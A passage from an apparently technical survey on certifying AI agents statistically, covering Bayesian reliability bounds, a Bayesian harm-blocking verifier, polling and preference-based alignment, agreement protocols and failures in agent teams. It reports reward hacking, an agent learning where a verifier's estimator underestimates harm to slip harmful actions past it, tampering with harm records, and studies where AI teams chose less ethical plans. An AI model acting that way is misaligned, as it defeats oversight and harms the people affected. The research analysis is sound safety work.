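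A tester with only 10% prior confidence in the goal never reaches 95%, because confidence peaks at about 90%. Reaching 95% in this example requires prior confidence more than about 20 times as large as the doubt about independence. In one of Salako and Zhao's own examples, with 100,000 clean trials, a 0.35% doubt about independence raises the 99% limit on the failure rate from about 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 10.

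A few failures can help, because they prove that the trials do not all repeat the first outcome. Confidence can then approach certainty, though only after many more trials without a failure. But if the failures are isolated and the assessor suspects this kind of dependence at least as strongly as they believe in the goal, worst-case confidence stays at zero regardless of later results.

The collapse also doesn't occur if the system might have no faults, since a faultless system would produce a perfect record of any length. With 90% prior confidence in faultlessness and the same 1% doubt, confidence levels off at 98.9%. Salako and Zhao apply this case to the protection system of a nuclear reactor, which can be simple enough for a belief in faultlessness to be reasonable. They don't extend it to the software of autonomous cars, which relies on machine learning.

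### Predicting the next deployment

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the method from failure rates to the probability that the next m trials will all succeed. Under a uniform prior, 4,602 clean trials give a 99% chance of 46 more. Salako and Muhammad then keep only that prior's probabilities that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, or above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior with these three probabilities requires 46,861 clean trials for the same 99% chance. The smooth shape of the uniform prior therefore saved about 42,000 trials.

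After one failure, the totals are 9,229 trials under the uniform prior and 52,320 under the worst one. If the upper dividing line were above about 1 in 4,600 instead of at 1 in 10,000, no number of clean trials could make up for a failure. The worst prior for this question differs from the worst prior for a limit on the failure rate. An assessor who uses one in place of the other gets an answer that looks conservative but may be too optimistic.

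Prior confidence that a system has no faults matters most for long deployments. Without a prior, keeping the risk of any failure to 1% took 298 clean trials per deployed episode. With 90% confidence that the system has no faults, the worst-case formula requires only about 3.4. The two guarantees differ somewhat, because the second also averages over uncertainty about the failure rate. Still, the lower requirement makes it possible to certify a long deployment partly from earlier operation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes such a scheme, called confidence bootstrapping, in which a staged deployment limits the early risk while safe operation improves the predictions.

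A single failure, however, proves that the agent is not faultless. If the assessor has stated no other belief, the worst-case chance of a deployment without failures then falls to zero.

### Beliefs about the world

A tester can also be uncertain about what an agent's actions will do. The guaranteed-safe framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, which consists of a world model, a specification and a verifier, allows for this uncertainty by letting the world model be a probability distribution over many models. The world model should cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

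*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out one version of this. Its world model is a distribution over theories, each of which gives probabilities for everything the system might observe. The specification is a yes-or-no variable for harm. Before each action, the verifier calculates an upper bound on the chance of harm and blocks the action if the bound exceeds a threshold. It is enough for the true theory to have a prior probability above zero, whereas the filter proposed by Berdoz and Wattenhofer needed a limit on the error of a single world model.

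Averaging over the theories could underestimate the risk. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of experts, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If that expert is in the minority, the average can be far too low. The most pessimistic expert's estimate is a safe bound, but it is useless if that expert is absurdly pessimistic. The solution is to use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

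If the observations are independent, the verifier multiplies each theory's current probability by the chance of harm it predicts, and adopts the prediction of the theory with the highest product. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, this prediction is at least as high as the true chance of harm. They don't give the number of observations needed, so nobody can use the theorem to tell when the guarantee starts to hold.

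For dependent observations, such as those an agent collects as it acts, they prove a bound that holds from the start. Suppose there are 1,000 theories with equal prior probability, and δ is 0.05. One divided by the true theory's probability does not grow on average as data arrive, so, like the score in the sequential test, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever growing 20-fold. With at least 95% probability, then, the true theory's probability never falls below a twentieth of its prior, or 0.00005. The verifier sets a cut-off just under this number and keeps every theory whose probability is at least the cut-off times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. With at least 95% probability, this set always includes the true theory, so the highest probability of harm predicted by any theory in the set is a valid upper bound for every action at every time.

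Suppose the data leave three theories, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001. Under these theories, the chance of harm from an action is 0, 1% and 60% respectively. The weighted average chance of harm is about 0.1%, but the third theory is probable enough to pass the cut-off, so the bound is 60%.

Such caution takes a lot of evidence to overcome. If one theory wrongly predicts that a harmless action causes harm 1 time in 1,000, the verifier drops that theory only after about 9,900 harmless outcomes, assuming that the true theory has by then gained most of the probability. The agent may not be able to collect that evidence itself, because the verifier may be blocking the action. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, and they list excessive caution as an unsolved problem.

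### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the verifier in a simple game. In each episode, an agent chooses up to 25 times among ten actions. The actions' average rewards depend on ten hidden yes-or-no values, so there are 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a certain threshold causes an explosion and ends the episode, so the agent's goal of earning rewards conflicts with safety.

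Over 10,000 episodes, a very low cut-off led to few explosions and little reward, because the verifier rejected almost every action. With a cut-off close to 1, the verifier rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate cut-offs, it performed about as well as the simple average over theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. But the theorem guarantees nothing in this game for cut-offs above 1/1,024. With large cut-offs, the verifier usually underestimated the harm of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

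Even a verifier given the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk per action. If every action carries that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions is 93%.

The game also favoured the method because the experimenters drew the hidden values from the same uniform distribution that the verifier used as its prior.

### Does the prior decide the answer?

Critics can object that the results of these methods mostly reflect the assessor's initial beliefs. In the vehicle example, 69 million miles raise confidence only from 90% to 95%, and an assessor who starts at 95% needs no miles. A company that wants a certificate therefore has a reason to start with high confidence. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that, for extremely strict targets, the partial beliefs "strongly influence the inference".

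One reply is that tests without a prior also rest on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that any empirical evaluation requires some strong assumptions, for example that test inputs resemble those in deployment. Conservative Bayesian inference at least reduces the prior belief to a single number that others can dispute.

Finding a basis for that number is harder. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar, similarly verified systems that turned out to be free of safety faults. Showing with 95% confidence that at least 90% of such designs meet their goal would require a random sample of 29 designs, all of which met it. Showing that just one car is 100 times safer than human drivers takes about 27 billion miles without a death, so road records cannot justify the belief that was supposed to replace road testing. Verifying a simple safety system, such as one that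 only stops the car, might justify it. For the refund agent, the equivalent would be a fixed payment limit in ordinary code, but this would give confidence only about overpayments, not other kinds of misconduct.

An unfavourable prior over theories about the world does less damage. With 10,000 equally likely theories instead of 1,000, it would take about 2,300 more harmless outcomes to drop the mistaken one, because the number of outcomes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of theories. But if the true theory isn't on the list, the bound can fail no matter how much data is collected.

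In that case, Bengio and colleagues note, independent data lead to whichever theories are closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The closest theory may be more dangerous than one further away. Suppose an action causes harm 1 time in 10,000, and each observation also includes a fair coin flip. One theory puts the harm at 1 in 10 million and has the correct probability for the coin. Another has the correct probability of harm but gives heads a 52% chance. The first has a divergence of 0.0006 and the second 0.0008, so the data eventually favour the theory that understates the harm a thousandfold. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe to act on.

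As long as the recording works, data also can't distinguish a theory about when harm occurs from a theory about when the system records harm. With a low enough cut-off, the verifier keeps both theories and can treat tampering with the records as a harm in itself.

Finally, no computer can calculate these probabilities exactly for a realistic set of theories. Bengio and colleagues expect to train a neural network to estimate them, but δ does not include the network's errors. An agent that learns where the network underestimates the probability of harm could get harmful actions past the verifier, even if the prior is right.

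## Consulting many people and reaching agreement among many parties

To certify that an agent serves a society well, a tester must know what the society's members want, even if the tester already knows exactly what the agent's actions will do. A random sample of people is often enough to find out, but not when welfare depends on a few people whom the sample may miss, or when people only say which of two options they prefer. Polling people does not resolve their disagreements, so researchers have also studied how much communication it takes to reach agreement.

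### How many people to ask

Lemma 5 of Berdoz and Wattenhofer covers a poll that draws n of a society's N members at random and asks nobody twice. Suppose utilities lie between a and b, and welfare is the average utility. The probability that the sample's average is off by ε or more is at most

2·exp( −2nε² / [(1 − n/N)·(1 + 1/r)·(b − a)²] ),

where r is the smaller of n and N − n. This is Hoeffding's inequality with two corrections. The factor 1 − n/N makes the bound tighter when the poll reaches a large share of the society, because few people are then left who could change the result. The factor 1 + 1/r is close to 1 unless the poll includes very few people or almost everyone.

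With utilities between 0 and 1 and ε = δ = 0.05, a society of 1,000 has to ask 426 people, while a society of 10 million, or even an infinitely large one, has to ask 739. The random error in an average depends on how many people answer and hardly at all on the size of the society.

For other welfare functions, the proof applies the same inequality to transformed utilities, such as their logarithms for the geometric mean, and then converts the result back. The conversion can magnify small errors, so the poll has to be larger. If utilities lie between 0.1 and 1, a society of 10 million needs these numbers for the same ε and δ:

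| Welfare function | People to ask |
|---|---|
| Average | 599 |
| Geometric mean | About 4,300 |
| Harmonic mean (q = −1) | About 233,000 |
| Minimum | 9.5 million |

The first three numbers are sufficient but may be larger than necessary. The last one is unavoidable without further knowledge. If one person is much worse off than everyone else, a poll of n people from a population of N misses that person with probability 1 − n/N, so even a poll of one million people out of ten million would fail 90% of the time. Berdoz and Wattenhofer therefore exclude the minimum and the maximum from their theorems. They suggest that assumptions about how utilities are distributed could reduce the numbers. For example, if at least 1% of people are about as badly off as the worst-off person, a random sample of 299 includes at least one of them with 95% probability.

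### Why the planner has to ask almost everyone

The planner that Berdoz and Wattenhofer build from a world model asks n people to rate simulated states. For average welfare, their theorem is satisfied if

n ≥ N / (1 + N/(2K)),

where K is the number of simulated next states behind each reward estimate. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, K was about 7.6 × 10⁸. A society of 10 million would then have to consult 9.93 million people, or 99.3% of its members, to choose policies by their average welfare.

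An ordinary poll has one question and an acceptable error of 0.05. The proof requires an error of at most about 0.0012, because small errors accumulate over the planner's later decisions. At δ = 0.05, that precision alone requires about 1.1 million people. The rest of the increase comes from the number of questions. The same people rate the states throughout a tree of about 10⁷⁰⁸ simulated states, and their average rating must be accurate everywhere in the tree. The proof uses the union bound to guarantee this, so each average must have a chance of error below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

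The required number levels off as the society grows, but only at 2K, about 1.5 billion people. For a world of 8 billion people, the required number is 1.3 billion.

This number is again sufficient, but the proof is very conservative because the union bound doesn't account for the similarity between a person's ratings of similar states. For example, if everyone's utility were a weighted sum of a few known features, a poll that measured the average weights accurately would cover every state in the tree.

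### When people only compare options

These polls ask people to report their utilities as numbers. If people only say which of two answers they prefer, their choices may not show how much an answer matters to them. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the resulting loss. They define the distortion of an alignment method as the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, of the highest possible average utility to the average utility that the method achieves.

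In their model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers answer x to answer y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−κ·[u(x) − u(y)])).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and κ measures how reliably choices follow utilities. With κ = 10, users choose the better answer about 73% of the time when its utility is higher by 0.1 and about 99% of the time when it is higher by 0.5.

Suppose there are 99 ordinary answers and one special answer. For 54% of users, each ordinary answer has a utility of 0.25 and the special one has a utility of 0. For the other 46%, the special answer has a utility of 1 and the ordinary ones have a utility of 0. With κ = 10, every answer wins half of its comparisons with every other answer, because the first group is larger but chooses less reliably. Yet the special answer has an average utility of 0.46, while each ordinary answer has an average of 0.14.

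If each user makes only one comparison, the developer cannot tell which answer is special, however many users take part. Any method must give at least one of the 100 answers a probability of 1% or less. If that is the special answer, users lose about 0.32 in average utility. A certificate based on such comparisons therefore cannot guarantee a tolerance ε below 0.32 for this choice.

Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user, every method has a distortion of at least

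(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ)),

which is about 5 for κ = 10. The bound rises as people's choices become more reliable. This seems backwards, but occasional mistakes carry information: people rarely choose the worse answer when the difference is large and often do when it is small. If nobody ever made a mistake, a choice would reveal nothing about the size of the difference.

Distortion also depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard approach, fits one reward function as if all the comparisons came from a single user, then trains the model to maximise it. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in users' comparisons on average. Its distortion matches the lower bound, while RLHF's is at least about twice as high for large κ.

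Developers normally also keep the trained model close to the original one. Under this constraint, Nash learning has the same guarantee relative to the best policy allowed, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with κ.

Asking each user more questions could help. In the example, a user who prefers the special answer to one ordinary answer is more likely than others to prefer it to a second ordinary answer. But Gölz and colleagues show that many voting rules, including RLHF and Nash learning, have the same minimum distortion however many comparisons each user makes. A better method would have to use the links between one user's answers. Halpern and colleagues describe other ways to learn how strongly people feel, such as asking for the best of three answers or recording how long a person takes to choose.

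### A guarantee for every group

A policy with high average utility can still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance. The groups may overlap, so one user could count as a student, a parent and a Spanish speaker. With G groups, a separate policy for each combination would mean training up to 2ᴳ policies, most of them on little data.

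Their algorithm keeps one policy per group. When a user arrives, it combines the policies of all the groups to which the user belongs, shows the user two answers and updates those policies according to the choice. The margin of one policy over another is the share of comparisons it wins minus the share it loses. With probability at least 1 − δ, no fixed mixture of answers beats the learned policy in any group by a margin of more than

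8√x + 8x, where x = (c − 1)·h / (n·p).

Here c is the number of possible answers, p is the group's share of the population, and n is the number of users, each of whom makes one comparison. The factor h grows with the logarithms of the number of groups and of 1/δ, and depends on how far the policy may move from the original model.

Suppose there are four answers and ten groups, the smallest group is 10% of the population, δ is 0.05, and the policy may move freely. Limiting the margin to 0.1 then takes about 2.3 million comparisons. With 1,000 groups, none smaller than 10%, it takes 4.1 million. With ten groups, the smallest only 1% of the population, it takes about 23 million. Adding groups therefore requires relatively few extra comparisons, but protecting small groups requires many more because few of the sampled users belong to them.

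A margin of 0.1 still allows a large loss of welfare. With κ = 10, it guarantees each group only a fifth of the average utility of its best fixed mixture, minus 0.02. Brodkey and colleagues show that the factor of one fifth is the best possible if group membership gives no information about preferences. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite answer and the policy can choose it, the group's distortion approaches 1 as the amount of data grows.

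Losses in practice may be much smaller than the worst case. Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees and found an average distortion of 1.08 for the worst-served group, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. That group therefore got about 93% of the utility of its best fixed mixture, compared with 78% under Nash learning. The comparisons were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show how well the model describes real choices.

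### How messages can produce agreement

A welfare function settles disagreements by formula. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) studies how N parties can instead agree on M objectives by exchanging messages. The parties agree when every two parties' expectations are within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ.

Each party starts with a set of states it considers possible. When a party announces its current expectation, the others rule out every state in which it would have announced a different one.

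Suppose a plan works only if a server and its backup are both running. Alice can see the server, an AI system can see the backup, and each thinks the part it can't see has a 50% chance of running. Both are running. Alice announces a 0.5 probability that the plan will work. She would have announced 0 if the server were down, so the AI system now knows that the server is running. The AI system then announces 1, from which Alice can conclude that the backup is running too, and they agree after two messages.

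In this example, the parties share a prior. If they don't, Nayebi's protocol continues until their remaining beliefs fit some common prior, and the parties then reason from that prior. To bound the number of messages, let D be the number of possible states. Each party's knowledge divides the states into groups, where the party can't tell apart the states within a group. Every informative message splits at least one group. N parties can have at most ND groups in total, so there can be at most about ND splits. By a theorem of Hellman and Samet, a common prior must exist by the time no group can be split further. A message may have to pass through every party before it reaches someone who learns from it, so this stage takes at most about N²D messages per objective.

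The parties then need about N⁷/(ε²δ²) further messages per objective, by an extension of a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Dividing δ among the M objectives gives a total of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

Sending only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of exact numbers leaves this order unchanged.

The proof assumes that some message will surprise somebody as long as the parties disagree, but this can be false when their priors differ. Suppose Alice thinks a supplier is 90% likely to deliver, the AI system thinks 50%, and neither has any private information. Their announcements rule out no possibilities, so they disagree forever. The upper bound therefore needs a further condition, for example that the parties keep receiving new information about the true state.

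### What more parties and objectives cost

Nayebi also proves a lower bound. For some objectives and priors, every protocol has to exchange at least on the order of

MN²·log(1/ε)

bits. The table compares the bounds for five objectives, ten parties, 1,000 states and ε = δ = 0.05, leaving out unknown constant factors:

| | Starting value | N doubled | M doubled | ε halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, in bits | 2,200 | 8,600 | 4,300 | 2,700 |
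| First part of upper bound, in messages | 500,000 | 2 million | 1 million | 500,000 |
| Second part of upper bound, in messages | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ | 8 × 10¹⁴ |

Doubling the number of parties multiplies the lower bound by 4 and the second part of the upper bound by 128. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* describes the bounds as tight up to polynomial terms and suggests using them to set governance thresholds. In this example, the two bounds are about eleven orders of magnitude apart, a gap far too wide for setting thresholds.

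The N² in the lower bound is also doubtful. In the construction behind it, each party has a private number for every objective, and the objective is proportional to the sum of these numbers. Any two parties need to exchange about log(1/ε) bits to agree on it. The 2025 proof multiplies this by the number of pairs, but the pairs don't need separate exchanges, because one party could collect all the numbers and send everyone the total. With 100 parties, one objective and ε = δ = 0.05, this takes fewer than 2,500 bits, while adding up the pairs gives about 16,000. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of bits grows in proportion to N. The construction therefore supports a lower bound of order MN·log(1/ε), and a quadratic lower bound would need a different proof.

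The growth with M is more secure, because the parties hold separate numbers for every objective. But this independence also makes the construction a worst case, since real objectives overlap. Someone who explains what honesty requires in a sales pitch also says something about honesty in a medical report, so a thousand related objectives may take much less communication than a thousand unrelated ones.

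None of this depends on the number of states. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* also gives a lower bound that does:

MN²·(Dν + log(1/ε)).

The prior distance, ν, measures how much the parties would have to change their beliefs to share a prior. D can make the bound enormous, since 40 yes-or-no facts can describe about a trillion different states. But the bound covers only protocols that first construct a common prior in a particular way and in which no single bit changes the likelihood of a message by more than a constant factor. It also assumes a special arrangement of what the parties know at the start. The paper proves only a minimum of order MN²·(ν + log(1/ε)) when it drops the condition about constructing a prior but limits how far beliefs may drift apart. If the parties already share a prior, ν is zero and D disappears from both bounds. Aaronson had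 shown that two such parties need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are.

### Parties with limited computing power

People and language models can't calculate these expectations exactly, so Nayebi considers parties that can only evaluate an objective in a given state and draw random samples from each other's beliefs. To interpret a message, a party simulates what the sender might have said under different circumstances. That depends on how the sender interpreted the previous message, and so on back to the first message. The simulation branches at every message, so the computing time grows exponentially with the number of messages. Because the number of messages can grow with the number of states, D, the upper bound on computing time is exponential in D. It is also exponential in the number of parties and objectives.

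The resulting numbers are hard to take literally. In one example, two parties have a common prior and one objective, ε = δ = 1/2, and the world has only one possible state, so there is nothing to disagree about. The 2025 version still gives about 10 to the power of 26 billion basic operations. The later conference paper gives an exponent of about 19 trillion for an otherwise identical example. Both figures are upper bounds for one protocol, and the exponent grew 700-fold because of the proof, although the task was no harder.

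*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* adds a lower bound for protocols of this kind. Suppose two parties have the same beliefs, except that one of them gives a rare state an extra probability of ν. A party that learns about the other's beliefs only by random sampling needs about 1/ν samples to notice the difference, or about a million if ν is one in a million. The paper chooses ν = e^(−D), where D is the number of states, so the number of samples grows exponentially with D. With 100 states, it is about 10⁴³.

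Rare states need not be that rare. If all D states were equally likely, each would have a probability of 1/D, and the number of samples needed would grow only in proportion to D.

Agreement is also possible without finding the needle. If two priors differ by one in a million, their expectations of an objective between 0 and 1 differ by at most about one in a million, far less than a tolerance of 0.05. The needle matters when the rare state is so harmful that the tolerance, ε, has to be tiny. For example, if a catastrophe scores 1 and an ordinary mistake scores one millionth, using a tolerance of 0.05 would mean ignoring ordinary mistakes and any catastrophe less likely than 5%.

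### Whether reward hacking is inevitable

Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores well on the objective it was given while defeating its purpose. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* uses the needle argument and the lower bound that includes D to conclude that "reward hacking is globally inevitable" in large state spaces.

The theorems support the narrower conclusion that checking every rare state by random sampling is infeasible. For reward hacking to follow, the reward also has to be wrong in some of the states testers missed, and the agent has to reach those states and benefit from the error. The model contains no such agent, only parties that exchange messages about objectives they are trying to estimate. Some safeguards, such as a fixed payment limit for the refund agent, also work in states nobody has examined.

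Nayebi responds to the objection that real people and AI systems are not perfect reasoners by arguing that their flaws can only make agreement harder. This is right for any given task. But the lower bounds are for ideal reasoners on worst-case tasks, so they don't show that the tasks people care about are hard.

Parties can agree and still be wrong. Nayebi responds that safety should be judged from a human perspective, because there is no consensus on an absolute definition and people can often recognise what they want without being able to specify it. He adds that people have a reason to cooperate, because the AI system is trying to agree with them about something they already prefer. However, the agreement criterion is met whether the AI system adopts the human's view or persuades the human to adopt its own.

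### Fewer objectives and critical situations

Nayebi identifies several conditions that would make agreement easier to reach. AI systems learn largely from human-generated data, so their priors may already be close to people's. Beliefs may also have a simple structure. If a state consists of 40 independent yes-or-no facts, a party that learns three of them can fix those and sample the other 37 one at a time, without going through a trillion states.

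The main proposal in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* is to seek agreement on a small set of objectives. Reducing 200 objectives to five would cut the lower bound by a factor of 40 and the second part of the upper bound by a factor of 64,000. The paper cites separate work by Nayebi that proposes such a set for corrigibility, meaning that an agent lets people correct it or switch it off. But such an agreement wouldn't cover the other 195 objectives, so the parties would need to be sure that an agent can't do serious damage through what they left out.

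The paper also recommends concentrating on "safety-critical slices", the situations where a mistake would matter most, and giving each slice its own ε and δ. Suppose a dangerous situation arises in 1 of 10,000 tasks, and the tester wants to show that the agent fails in it at most 1 time in 1,000. At δ = 0.05, this takes 2,995 trials of that situation with no failures. The tester can set up the situation deliberately instead of running about 30 million random tasks to see it that often. For 20 such situations with a joint δ of 0.05, about 120,000 trials with no failures are enough.

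Staged situations have to resemble the real ones, and somebody has to think of them first. Random testing has some chance of finding a dangerous situation that nobody thought of.

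## Certifying groups of interacting agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, where one plans the work and others write code, check results or search for information. Even if every agent is certified individually, the team's safety also depends on whether the agents fail on the same tasks and whether they behave differently when working together.

### From one failure rate to a hundred

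Suppose 100 agents each handle one task, and each fails with probability 0.001. By the union bound, the chance that at least one fails is at most 10%, however their failures are related. If the failures are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If the agents share a flaw and always fail together, it is 0.1%.

Shared failures therefore help when a single failure is enough to cause harm. They hurt when harm requires several failures at once, as with safeguards that back each other up:

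| How the failures are related | At least one of 100 agents fails | Two safeguards both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.5% | 1 in a million |
| Always together | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Unknown | At most 10% | At most 1 in 1,000 |

Suppose the company wants at most a 0.1% chance that any of the 100 agents fails. Certifying each agent separately, at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and a δ of 0.0005, would take 76 million clean trials in total. If the company considers all the records together, about 300,000 clean trials are enough at δ = 0.05. This is because, if the 100 failure rates add up to more than 0.001, the agents have less than a 5% chance of all getting through 2,996 separate trials each without a failure.

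The company could instead use those runs to test the whole group, since 2,995 clean trials with all 100 agents working together give the same limit. With the group test, the company doesn't have to assume that each agent behaves in the group as it does alone.

### How often agents fail together

Agents that run on the same language model can share most of their failures. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested pairs of agents on tasks such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and scored the results with ordinary code. In one condition, both agents ran on Mistral Small, and the first handed its work to the second. One agent failed on 39.4% of 6,000 tasks and the other on 37.2%. If these failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of tasks and both would have succeeded on 38.1%. Instead, both failed on 36.3%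 and both succeeded on 59.7%. Multiplying the separate rates therefore underestimated the success rate of a team that needs both agents to succeed, and overestimated it for a team that needs only one.

The handover could explain some of this, because a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's task harder. But copies that could not see each other's work also tended to fail together. When at least one of the two failed, both failed about 83% of the time. In the handover, this figure was 90%, and replacing the second agent with a model from another developer reduced it only to 79%. Whether two different models came from the same developer made no consistent difference. The replacements also differed in ability, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of ability.

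Bhardwaj and colleagues cite *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a study of a three-agent system in which joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. The figure describes only two of the agents, neither of them a language model. One is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the other compares each case with the five most similar past cases. The third agent only decides which prediction to use and which cases to send to a human. On 82,332 records of network traffic, the two classifiers misjudged the severity of 19.3% and 19.7% of cases. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong in 13.4%.

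The correction factor depends on the error rates as well as on how strongly the errors are correlated, so 3.53 does not apply generally. Perfectly shared errors would give a factor of only about 5 at these error rates, but 1,000 for two safeguards that each fail 1 time in 1,000. The factor for the two Mistral agents is only 2.5, although their failures were more strongly correlated than the classifiers' (0.92 compared with 0.61).

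McDonnell and colleagues mainly study systems that call in a human when the agents disagree. In their system, 57% of errors occurred when the classifiers agreed. Enlarging the random forest made it slightly more accurate but reduced disagreement from 15.3% to 13.8% of cases. The share of cases whose severity the system underrated rose from 1.8% to 2.2%. These changes are small, but they show that a more accurate agent can make this kind of oversight worse.

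### A bound without independence

A tester who knows nothing about how the agents' failures are related can still use the union bound, but it is often useless for unreliable agents. If four agents each succeed on 75% of tasks, their failures might never overlap, and then there would be no task on which all four succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better guarantee by also measuring how often the agents succeed together.

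Suppose three agents each succeed on 90% of tasks. By the union bound, all three succeed together on at least 70%. The bound is higher if the tester also knows that every pair succeeds together on 88%. The first agent then succeeds while the second fails on only 90% − 88% = 2% of tasks, and the same is true of the first and third. All three therefore succeed together on at least 90% − 2% − 2% = 86% of tasks.

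With real data, the method has three steps:

1. Run the agents on the same tasks and count how often each agent, each pair and, if possible, each group of three succeeds.
2. Use the Clopper–Pearson formula to put an interval around each of these frequencies, dividing δ among the intervals.
3. List every possible pattern of successes and failures, which for four agents means 16 patterns. Among all the ways to assign probabilities to the patterns that fit the intervals, find the one that makes it least likely that every agent succeeds.

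The last step gives the guaranteed success rate. If the frequencies were known exactly, no method could guarantee a higher rate from them. The same calculation, applied to failures instead of successes, would give an upper limit on the chance that all of a system's safeguards fail at once.

In a test with four Mistral agents and 717 tasks, all four succeeded on 53.3% of tasks. The guaranteed rate was 24.6% when the calculation used single agents and pairs, and 41.2% when it also used groups of three. But the tester had seen all four agents work on the same tasks, and applying the Clopper–Pearson formula directly to the 53.3% gives a lower limit of about 50%. The more complicated calculation is useful when nobody has run the complete group, for example because a company assembles new teams from agents it has tested only in groups of three.

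A tester could instead fit a statistical model of how the failures are related, but the result may be wrong without any warning. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a case in which three agents all succeeded 33.0% of the time, while a standard model that matched the success rates of each agent and each pair gave an estimate of 39.2%. The model's lower limits should have been right 95% of the time but were right 36% of the time with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong number.

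Their own method scales poorly because each additional agent doubles the number of patterns, so a group of 100 agents has about 10³⁰. The guarantee also stops holding if the company rearranges the agents.

### When working together changes the agents

Any bound that combines the results of separate tests assumes that agents behave the same way in a group as they do alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this by giving 12 tasks to single agents and to teams running on the same model. In ten tasks, the agents advised a client on a goal such as raising a bank's profits, in a situation modelled on conduct that US regulators had punished. In the other two, they wrote software. One program recommended news articles and could gain views by promoting misinformation. The other decided which hospital patients to treat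 for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping costs down.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. A language model graded the ethics of the consulting proposals from 1 to 7, using principles published by Anthropic, Claude's developer. The teams scored 2.9 points lower than the single agents. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned full marks, but the gap was still 2.3 points without refusals. In a blind rating of 74 proposals, people also judged the teams' work less ethical.

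The transcripts suggest two reasons. Agents with a narrow job, such as making financial projections, tended not to consider ethics at all. Agents that did raise concerns often got no reply, and the other agents stopped emailing them.

The gap depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared for the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same for the news recommender. The OpenAI models GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even as a single agent.

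The problem persists in newer Claude models. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the two software tasks to teams of one manager and eight coders, with about 30 runs for each model and type of team. The sepsis program was supposed to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those of single agents. The difference was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but at most about 5 with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On the news recommender, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a team's result on one task was a poor guide to its result on the other.

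Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to make the teams safer. In some teams, one coder became the safety lead, with responsibility for the safety of the whole program and permission to change any file. In others, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows how many more sepsis cases the programs caught than those of an ordinary team, on average across the models:

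| Arrangement | Gain in percentage points | Gain after adjusting for the agents' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 (possibly chance) | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 | 12 |

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The lead and document together were the most reliable solution on both tasks, but with Opus 4.6 they still left an 8-point gap on the news recommender.

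The last column adjusts for whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Agents in ordinary teams did these things less often because they kept to their own part of the program, which social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The adjustment removes most of the single agent's advantage, which suggests that this diffusion causes much of the gap. An experiment that changed only these behaviours would give stronger evidence, and on the news recommender the link was clear for only one model.

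### How one failure spreads

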